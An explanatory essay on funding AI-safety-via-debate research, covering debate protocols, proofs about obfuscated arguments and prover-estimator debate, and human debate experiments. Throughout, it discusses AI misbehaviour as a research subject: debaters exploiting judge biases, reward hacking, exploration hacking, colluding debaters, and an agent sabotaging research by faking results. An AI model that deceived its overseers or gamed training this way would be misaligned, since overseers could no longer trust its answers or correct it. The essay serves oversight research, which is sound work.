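# Funding alignment methods that only work once models are more capable

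## Why an alignment method may need more capable models

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of this work happens in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and that ability has limits. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. "Scalable oversight" refers both to this problem and to methods meant to solve it, in which a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judges the work of a stronger AI.

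Funders of such methods have to think about models that do not exist yet. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants from a £27m programme, warns that methods for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". A method can also fail on today's models because they lack abilities it relies on, while its inventors expect it to work on stronger ones. A funder who sees a method fail a test has to guess whether it would work on more capable models. The best-documented example of such a method is debate, which three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, when no language model could hold a debate worth judging.

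### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI players, judged by a human. Both players see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a model to win by having it play against itself. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. The hope is that this answer will be honest because dishonest answers lost during training.

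*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a debate over where the judge should go on holiday. Red says Alaska and Blue says Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would probably pick it. Red then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and Alaska moves ahead. Blue answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, Red can think of no reply, and Bali wins. Each reversal came from a fact that the judge could easily weigh once a debater had mentioned it.

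The debate about passports left out most of the possible arguments. Red could have complained that Bali is too hot, Blue could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Red could have praised Alaska's summers, and Blue could have pointed out that it is January. Red would have lost that exchange too. Irving and Askell trust the short debate because a good debater can predict which line of argument has the best chance. If Red chose the passport and still lost, the other lines would presumably have lost as well.

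The same reasoning explains why debate needs capable models. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end. That score is evidence about the opening if both players are strong, but very little evidence if they are beginners. Similarly, a four-line debate about passports can represent the whole tree of possible arguments only if the debaters would have found a better argument if one existed.

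To test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and nobody argues back. The judge can often ask the consultant questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned their consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a person also faces one unreliable expert with no one to contradict it. Making the consultant defend a falsehood half the time makes debate look better by comparison, so Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the consultant defend whatever answer it had come up with.

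### The threshold idea

Everything so far assumed a sensible judge. Irving and Askell think debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments they could never have invented and can drop a bias once a debater exposes it, so debate helps them reach conclusions they could not have worked out alone. A weak judge accepts arguments that flatter an existing bias and dismisses arguments against it. Training then rewards the debaters for exploiting that weakness, and the best player may be one that wins with "convincing but wrong arguments". If this picture is right, debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm below it.

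Funders should worry that, below the threshold, better debaters make things worse because they are better at finding the judge's weak spots. Such weak spots are not hard to find. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in some of which one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early anchor. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick, and the tricks helped both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure is better evidence that such tricks exist than of how often a debater would find them.

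Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". The zone between helping and harming could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Irving and Askell also don't know whether people in general are above or below it.

It may also be possible to lower the threshold, or improve the judge, without waiting for better models. Irving and colleagues suggested taking majority votes among several judges, selecting people who judge well, training them, and limiting debate to questions on which people are reliable. The format also mattered in one experiment. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average when the two sides worked towards agreement than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The experiment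 used only one pair of arguing models.

"Debate will work once models are stronger" can mean that the debaters must learn to argue better or that the judge must learn to judge better. The next generation of models may argue better, but it will not make a human judge better at judging.

### Four explanations for a failed test

If an experiment finds that judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, the simplest explanation is that the debaters argue too poorly and the judge never hears the decisive point. In that case, a funder who read the transcripts would find honest debaters overlooking evidence they had, and would expect more capable debaters to improve the results under the same rules and with the same judges. Michael and colleagues saw something close to this. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human, many of them from a university debating team, but made no difference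 when the debaters were GPT-4. Even among the humans, 46% of the judges' mistakes came in debates where the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

More capable debaters may not help a judge who cannot follow the debate. The judge votes the wrong way even though the right argument is in the transcript. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen, and a debate of 100 statements of which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. A sign of this problem is that results improve with a better judge but not with better debaters. Elasky and colleagues found a version of it among AI judges. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges checked the proposed answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise.

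Unstable training is harder to catch, because a model checked at the right moment can look fine. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both players learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one goes back to lying and wins. A funder would see scores that rise and then collapse, or one player winning almost everything. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw the second pattern at Google DeepMind. The AI judge favoured length, so their critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won on nearly every question. A word limit stopped that, and cutting the learning rate to a quarter kept the two-player training stable. Neither fix required a more capable model, so a funder who blamed weak models and waited for stronger ones would have waited unnecessarily.

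The remaining possibility is that the idea is wrong. Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a way to lie that seems very hard to refute. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps in it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest one can say only that each step has some small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart.

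Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. The liar claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor RSA-2048. The two researchers doubt that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. But they could build less obvious equivalents for all the physics questions they were studying, and this persuaded them that the problem was real. Skilled debaters and an attentive judge still get stuck when debate fails this way. Stronger models would not obviously help, since a stronger liar can write a longer argument. The solution would probably have to be different debate rules.

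All four failures can produce the same main result, a judge who is no more accurate than under consultancy. Transcripts are of limited help in telling the failures apart. If an honest debater insists that an argument contains an error but cannot locate it, the debater may be a weak model missing an easy flaw or a strong model facing a flaw no one could find. If a judge falls for a bad critique, the judge may be too weak for the task, or badly balanced training may have made the critic especially good at fooling that judge. Michael and colleagues could not determine the cause of their own null result. They wrote that GPT-4 might have been too poor at arguing and deceiving, or that they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions.

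Elasky and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to check before relying on debate whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The check takes little effort and looks well worth running, but so far they have tested it on only five pairings of models. The two pairings in which debate failed fell short on both counts, so we cannot tell from the data which shortfall caused the failures. Researchers can therefore still attribute almost any disappointing result to debaters that are still too weak, and no single experiment will rule that explanation out.

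### The upper limit

A method can also stop working because models become too capable. In debate with a human judge, the debaters improve with each generation while the judge stays much the same, so the capability gap grows. Debate might then work only while the debaters have learned to argue but not yet to win regardless of the truth.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide a way to think about this range. They treat oversight as a contest and rate both sides on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A model's skill at the contest stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once more ability brings no further advantage. The overseer's chance of winning is

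$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's skill and $E_H$ that of the system under oversight. Equal skill gives an even chance, and a system 400 points ahead leaves the overseer winning one time in eleven. If a human overseer's skill stands still while the other side's climbs, the chance can only fall.

On three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues used to test debate, stronger models made better judges, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. This suggests that the upper limit lies beyond the models they tested. However, their set-up assumed that debaters really oppose each other, and they note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

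In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on simple oversight methods. They found that human evaluators had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some AI-written solutions may rest on arguments people cannot evaluate.

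The original theory has no such ceiling, because a good enough judge only has to check one small step, however clever the debaters are. The ceiling comes from human error, particularly errors that a debater can steer towards. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes how people might be wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, yet trained debaters might still bring nearly every dispute down to questions in that fraction.

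One way around the limit is to let the judge improve too. Kenton and colleagues point out that each generation of models could judge the next, which would stop the gap between the judge and the model being judged from growing. This approach depends on AI judges, and the early evidence on them is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate but gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit.

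A funder considering a method like this can pay for the work now, wait until models are strong enough to test it properly, pay in stages, or back only methods that help with current models. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving did something similar to paying in stages in a recent alignment grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52M of the money depends on hiring success and computing needs.

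## What mathematical results about debate can show in advance

In 2018 nobody could test a debate between language models, but researchers could already prove things about one, because debate is a game with fixed rules. People can often work out what perfect players would do in a game before anyone plays it well. If a weak judge would go wrong even with perfect debaters, better models will not fix the method, and a funder should spend the money elsewhere. If perfect debaters would lead the judge to the truth, debate could start to work as models get closer to perfect play.

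### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program and asked how hard a problem it could solve with help. The program had to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one adviser gives it an argument to check, it can solve the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is very hard to find. With two perfect debaters taking turns, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

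To see where the extra power comes from, suppose a debate lasts six turns and the speaker has ten possible replies at each turn. That makes $10^6$, or a million, possible debates. A judge who spent a minute on each would need almost two years without sleep. Alice, who speaks first, can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4\,\exists x_5\,\forall x_6:\; H(q,x_1,\dots,x_6)=1$$

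Here $q$ is the question, $x_1$ to $x_6$ are the six statements, and $H$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning Alice wins. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge picks her. If it is true, Alice wins against any Bob by playing perfectly, and if it is false, a perfect Bob wins. The judge reads only the six statements the players actually make.

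Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can reduce a huge calculation to simple steps that a judge can check. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to subtract and test whether that number is prime, but Bob has to know the right count at every split.

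Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They claim that the models and their training would set the limit, rather than the judge's feedback. They also found that, even in theory, the halving trick can be used to check a long simulation only if the simulation involves no randomness. Otherwise, Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. They left that problem open.

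### How much the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge must look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this in bits, the single zeros and ones of the transcript. They call the smallest number that suffices the "debate query complexity" of a problem. In their basic procedure Alice writes out the result of every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then looks up Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a calculation of $s$ steps this takes at most

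$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A calculation of about a million steps needs 23, and doubling its length adds one more. Using the same trick on the judge's own work, they proved that for every problem in PSPACE the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

"Debate is efficient with your time" estimates that a judge needs about 20 queries to settle a million-bit question, however hard the problem. That seems a little low. Twenty is the minimum if the answer depends on the whole question, but the guaranteed upper bound depends on how much work it would take to check the debate in full. If that took a trillion steps, the bound would be 43. This is still tiny, but it doesn't count the length of the transcript, in which one debater has to write out all trillion steps. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists as open questions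 whether the result holds without that assumption and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano found out how much debate depends on unlimited computing power. They described obfuscated arguments, which are hard-to-refute arguments for false claims and are surprisingly easy to build. To defend a false claim F, a liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, since "if A, then F" is false if A is true and true if A is false. The honest debater can't say which one is false without settling A. The liar then defends each of the two in the same way, which makes four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and still only one is false.

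In an argument of 1,000 steps with one flaw that neither side can locate, checking one step at random finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a model in training would tell about 1,000 lies, on average, before being penalized for one. Checking 100 steps finds the flaw 10% of the time, and checking 500 finds it half the time.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also toss coins. This removes nearly all of debate's theoretical advantage over a single written argument. Human debaters and some analysis were enough to discover this without a stronger model, so anyone funding debate research in 2021 could have known that the original rules needed replacing.

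### Rules for debaters with limited time

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, in their version of debate, the debater arguing for the right answer can expect the larger payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A model that wrote some software, for example, would have to document why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A dishonest debater then has no hard step in which to hide a flaw. However, some true conclusions may have no written argument of manageable length, especially those a model has reached by learning patterns from many examples.

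The 2025 proposal goes back to debating only part of the argument and changes who has to find the fault. A "prover" splits a claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. This repeats until the last subclaim, which a person judges. The prover scores only if it named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, and its score is proportional to the error. Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the prover scores in them by predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous ones.

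Suppose a liar presents 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false, and doesn't know which one. The estimator can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the liar picks, the estimate is almost certainly off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the liar gains almost nothing. Under the old rules, the honest side lost if it could not find the false subclaim.

An honest prover with 1,000 true subclaims, all essential, is in the same position, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two provers and rejects both. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small doubts about subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of published studies. If a sixth of all the studies turned out to be badly flawed, most of the remaining studies would still support the drug. A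 mathematical proof that fails if one line is wrong is not stable. The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly if asked. If either assumption fails, a good estimator can still stop a liar from winning, so the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe.

It is worth seeing what stability buys in numbers. Take a claim that rests on three tests, all favourable, any two of which would be enough. Let each test rest on three more in the same way, six levels down, so that there are 729 claims at the bottom. If each of the three tests has a 2% chance of being wrong, the claim above them has at most a 3% chance, because two must fail together. The ratio of these two numbers, 1.5, is the stability parameter $\rho$. With $d$ levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least

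$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} = \frac{1}{1.5^{7}} \approx \frac{1}{17}$$

and a good estimator can hold a prover that always lies close to zero. Under the old rules, with an opponent who picks subclaims at random, the difference between honesty and lying would be about 1/729. If the claim needed all three tests to hold, $\rho$ would be 3 and the advantage would vanish.

The theorem's bound on the computation the estimator needs rises about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, which is a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A debate about a question that depends on sixty drug studies would therefore have to present them to the estimator in small groups. A trained model might need far less computation than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

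In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's six authors found and repaired the error. This is embarrassing but also mildly reassuring for a funder, because outsiders can check a proof years before anyone can run the method, and paying them to do so costs little.

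The theorem's value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already thought that debate might handle arguments that can survive a few errors, but they believed many important decisions have no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the fragile arguments are mostly mathematical, in which case debaters could use proof-checking software on them. There is little data for either view, but people could start collecting some now by checking how often one mistaken subclaim overturns the answer to a real research question.

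### Judges who err in the same direction

Unlike human judges, the judge in these proofs is a program, or an "oracle" whose answers count as true. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone with neutral prior beliefs who does not know which side the untrusted model favours. Irving and colleagues worried about cases where the honest side's argument depends on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. UK AISI points out that the debate rules do not settle when to consult people or how to train them. A better proof about the rules would therefore not improve the judges.

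Judges' random mistakes matter less than shared ones, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. And if debaters can steer towards questions on which each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

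Theorists have begun to study this problem, known as judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues then tested juries. With weighted voting, groups of human judges went from 45.8% accuracy before a debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods they tried for combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges, as one would expect if models share blind spots. The case for juries is therefore weakest in training runs, where developers would most like to use them and where there are far too many debates for people to judge.

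### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imagined AI agent that is slightly better than people at AI research and works for a company inside an offline data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Its developers train it through debate and keep training it while it works. The prover-estimator proof came out after the safety case was written. With that proof, the claims the safety case needs stand roughly as follows.

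| What must hold | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Debaters with limited computing power can play the honest strategy | Proved for prover-estimator debate, given stable arguments and a prover that can answer every subclaim |
| A short debate gives the answer that the full tree of arguments would give | Proved under the same conditions |
| Arguments about real research questions are stable | Testable now |
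| Step-by-step argument favours true claims over false ones | Testable now, on questions with known answers |
| People judge the final small claims without much shared error | Testable now, on questions with known answers |
| AI models that stand in for human judges copy them faithfully | Testable now for present models; later models might misjudge on purpose |
| Training has reached the best strategy, and the model is not avoiding it | Testable only on later models, though researchers can try out detection methods now |
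| The model stays as honest at work as it was in training | Testable only on later models |
| A small share of wrong answers cannot add up to a disaster | Partly testable now; the rest depends on what later models can do |

The condition in the fourth row may be harder to meet than it looks. Buhl and colleagues suspect that some truths in AI research, such as which project is promising, come from experience and are hard to defend step by step. They also describe a false argument that uses one word in two senses in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate would not catch it, because the judge sees only one of those subclaims. An older technique catches such inconsistencies by questioning a debater about its earlier statements, but nobody has yet combined it with prover-estimator debate.

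Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument along these lines with present techniques. Their sketch is still useful to a funder because it breaks "debate might work one day" into separate claims, several of which researchers could disprove this year. For instance, if most real research questions turned out to have unstable arguments, the two proved rows would lose most of their practical value.

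### Whether training can find the honest strategy

The theorems describe equilibria, where neither player could do better by changing strategy, but they do not show that training will reach one. For example, in the prover-estimator proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a poor estimator and repeatedly correct it against the true answers to show that a good one of modest size exists. Obtaining those answers would take an exponential amount of computing, so nobody could build the estimator that way.

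Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training would do better. Computers can quickly solve games of this general type when the game is small enough to write down as a table, but debate is too large for that. Turning a model's learned hunches into explicit arguments might also require enormous trees of arguments. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. They have several ideas for detecting this, but no method they trust.

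No real system will play perfectly, so behavior near an equilibrium also matters. Irving and colleagues hoped but could not prove that nearly perfect players would be nearly honest. The 2025 theorem gives a partial answer, but it allows only small errors. In the example with three tests at each of six levels, guaranteeing that the prover is right at least 95% of the time requires both players to come within about 0.0006 of their best possible payoff. That margin is a hundredth of the honest prover's guaranteed reward. Each of the two assumptions may fail on at most one question in 1,700.

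These conditions are sufficient, but training may well help without meeting them. Kenton and colleagues reduced reward hacking with a simpler form of debate that has no such guarantee. The theorem also suggests how developers could notice a failure without knowing any of the right answers. If the prover cannot find stable arguments that it understands, its average reward should fall below a known level. This test only works if the estimator has learned to play well. A weak estimator, or one that is holding back, would let a dishonest prover collect a high reward and make a failed training run look like a success.

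A proof therefore mainly addresses one of the four explanations for a failed test, that the idea itself is wrong. If prover-estimator debate does badly with today's models on questions known to have stable arguments, the cause is more likely to be the debaters, the judge or the training than the rules. Experiments are needed to find out which of those three it is.

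## Experiments that use people or present problems in place of future models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggested using people as the debaters until AI systems could argue well enough. Two people who know a subject, one of whom is lying, argue in front of a judge who doesn't know it, and the experimenter sees whom the judge believes. Only the debaters are stand-ins, because the plan was always for people to judge the AI debates too.

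Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy in a debate is honest, which is harder to find out than whether honest people tend to win. If debaters are picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them has practised lying.

### What makes such a test informative

A debate experiment needs a question whose right answer the experimenter knows, so that the judge can be scored. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the debaters have to know more than the judge. The complete case for the right answer should be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could write it out and ignore the opponent. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say, so a question about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not work.

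Human liars also have "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time needed to invent a story. A judge who relies on these will do well in the experiment and badly against an AI. Finally, Irving and Askell wanted enough questions and people for proper statistics and, ideally, realistic tasks that involve known human biases. They admitted that these requirements conflict. For instance, experts who know enough to debate a hard scientific question may have practised only telling the truth during their careers.

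Irving and Askell had tried two kinds of debate informally. In the first, the debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters describe parts of the picture and mark them with rectangles, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only move that cannot be a lie. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas. They were wary of this result because a judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A person who is really looking at a dog can do that easily, while a person pretending it is a cat would struggle to make up details that fast, but an AI might do so easily.

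The other kind used experts in theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether P is probably the same as BPP, its counterpart for programs that may also toss coins. The debaters had little contact with the lay judge, so that their behavior wouldn't reveal who was lying. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar. Two debates are not much evidence about accuracy, but the first exposed a fault that the proofs could not have revealed, because the judge in a proof always understands the question.

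### Finding faults in the rules

Barnes and Christiano ran many more debates between people, mostly about physics, and changed the rules when they found a way for the liar to win. Some liars made vague statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at each statement for the opponent to question later.

The debate rules also rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever turns out to be closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a score that penalizes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses 0.14 points on average and the liar loses 0.27.

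These repairs did not work against the obfuscated arguments described above. One possible way around such arguments was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data, without needing an argument for each answer. Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for investigating this than more debates between people.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a different assumption behind debate, that people who each see only a small piece of an argument can together judge the whole of it. Ought calls this approach "factored cognition". One expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert picked quotations to undermine each step. Each step went to at least four judges who had not read the review, and a claim passed only if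 every step looked sound. The experiment included 49 such arguments and 2,722 judgments.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 65% when judges also saw quotations for and against the claim, and to 69% when they saw subclaims too. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cut-offs for a "sound" step after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices gave 59% or 55%. Even with the cut-offs that gave 69%, the judges accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, along with one of the 25 false ones, and Ought called the method brittle.

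The mistakes are more useful than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review. The second expert could answer only with quotations, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Letting that expert explain the problem in plain words might fix this, and a funder could pay for that experiment without waiting for a new model.

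### Debates about science fiction stories

Researchers at New York University led three larger experiments that used hard questions about short stories, mostly science fiction. Fiction suits these experiments because a judge who hasn't read the story can almost never guess the answer from general knowledge.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who could see the story for 90 seconds. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. In a follow-up survey,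 nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments and so could not rebut them, which makes it a stretch to call this a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments by ten professional writers. They kept the better-performing half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were fairly sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

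These results looked bad for debate. Weak models couldn't explain them, because people had written all the arguments, and a sample that the researchers graded from 1 to 10 averaged above 7.

Michael and colleagues then changed the set-up so that judges never saw the story, only the passages that the debaters chose to quote. Judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their own score. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Over 413 sessions, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

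| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

This conflicts with the earlier studies less than it seems. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with reading some well-chosen quotations and skimming the story, while Michael and colleagues compared it with questioning one expert who might be lying. Debate could beat a lone expert and still be no better than a good set of quotations. The later experiment doesn't rule this out, because none of its judges saw only quotations.

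### Why the contrast with GPT-4 matters

The judges, the rules and the type of question were much the same whether people or GPT-4 did the arguing. Skilled human debaters helped, so the rules and the judges were probably not the problem. The transcripts also suggest that the problem was GPT-4's arguing. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent's points.

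GPT-4 was also a poor liar. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it was defending the wrong answer and 74% if it was defending the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges therefore did well with GPT-4 consultants partly because GPT-4 lied badly, and this advantage should disappear as models learn to deceive. On this reading, a funder should expect a null result from GPT-4 even if debate will work later, and dropping debate because of that result would be a mistake.

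The evidence for this reading is weak, though. Debate was ten points better than consultancy when people argued and two points worse when GPT-4 did, a difference of twelve points. With so few sessions, the standard error of that difference is about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, while the group of debaters was changing, though they ran some checks for this. They point out that GPT-4 may have lied badly because its developers had trained it to be honest, in which case its lies are poor evidence of how well it could deceive. The result is worth retesting with better models, but it is only weak support for funding debate heavily.

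A third of the judges' mistakes in the experiment's human debates came from stopping too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round would be an easy fix. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right only 88% of the time.

Irving and Askell had hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform professionals. The top two judges in the experiment got all 36 of their debates right. But if 19 equally good judges each heard 18 debates, about one would have a perfect record by luck, so a funder would want to see the same two judges repeat the result.

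All these judges began with no opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, using both people and AI models as judges and giving some of the models the persona of a human judge. Debate beat consultancy with every type of judge. The models with personas were the most accurate, at up to 78.5%, ahead of the human judges. This is a problem if they are meant to replace people in experiments, because a model that judges better than people may not make the mistakes that an experimenter is looking for.

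### Comparing helped amateurs with experts

People can also stand in for the overseers of a future model. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model that has read far more medicine than they have. They can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors assess the result only at the end. The amateurs are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that the doctors can tell them whether they succeeded.

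*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified experiment of this kind. Participants answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong, and another 100 without it. The chatbot's help raised their accuracy from 57% to 75% on difficult exam questions, and from 49% to 77% on questions about stories they had no time to finish. The chatbot alone scored at best 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories. Experts' estimated accuracy was 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories, so this very simple method closed a little over half of the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exam questions, and almost two thirds of it on the stories.

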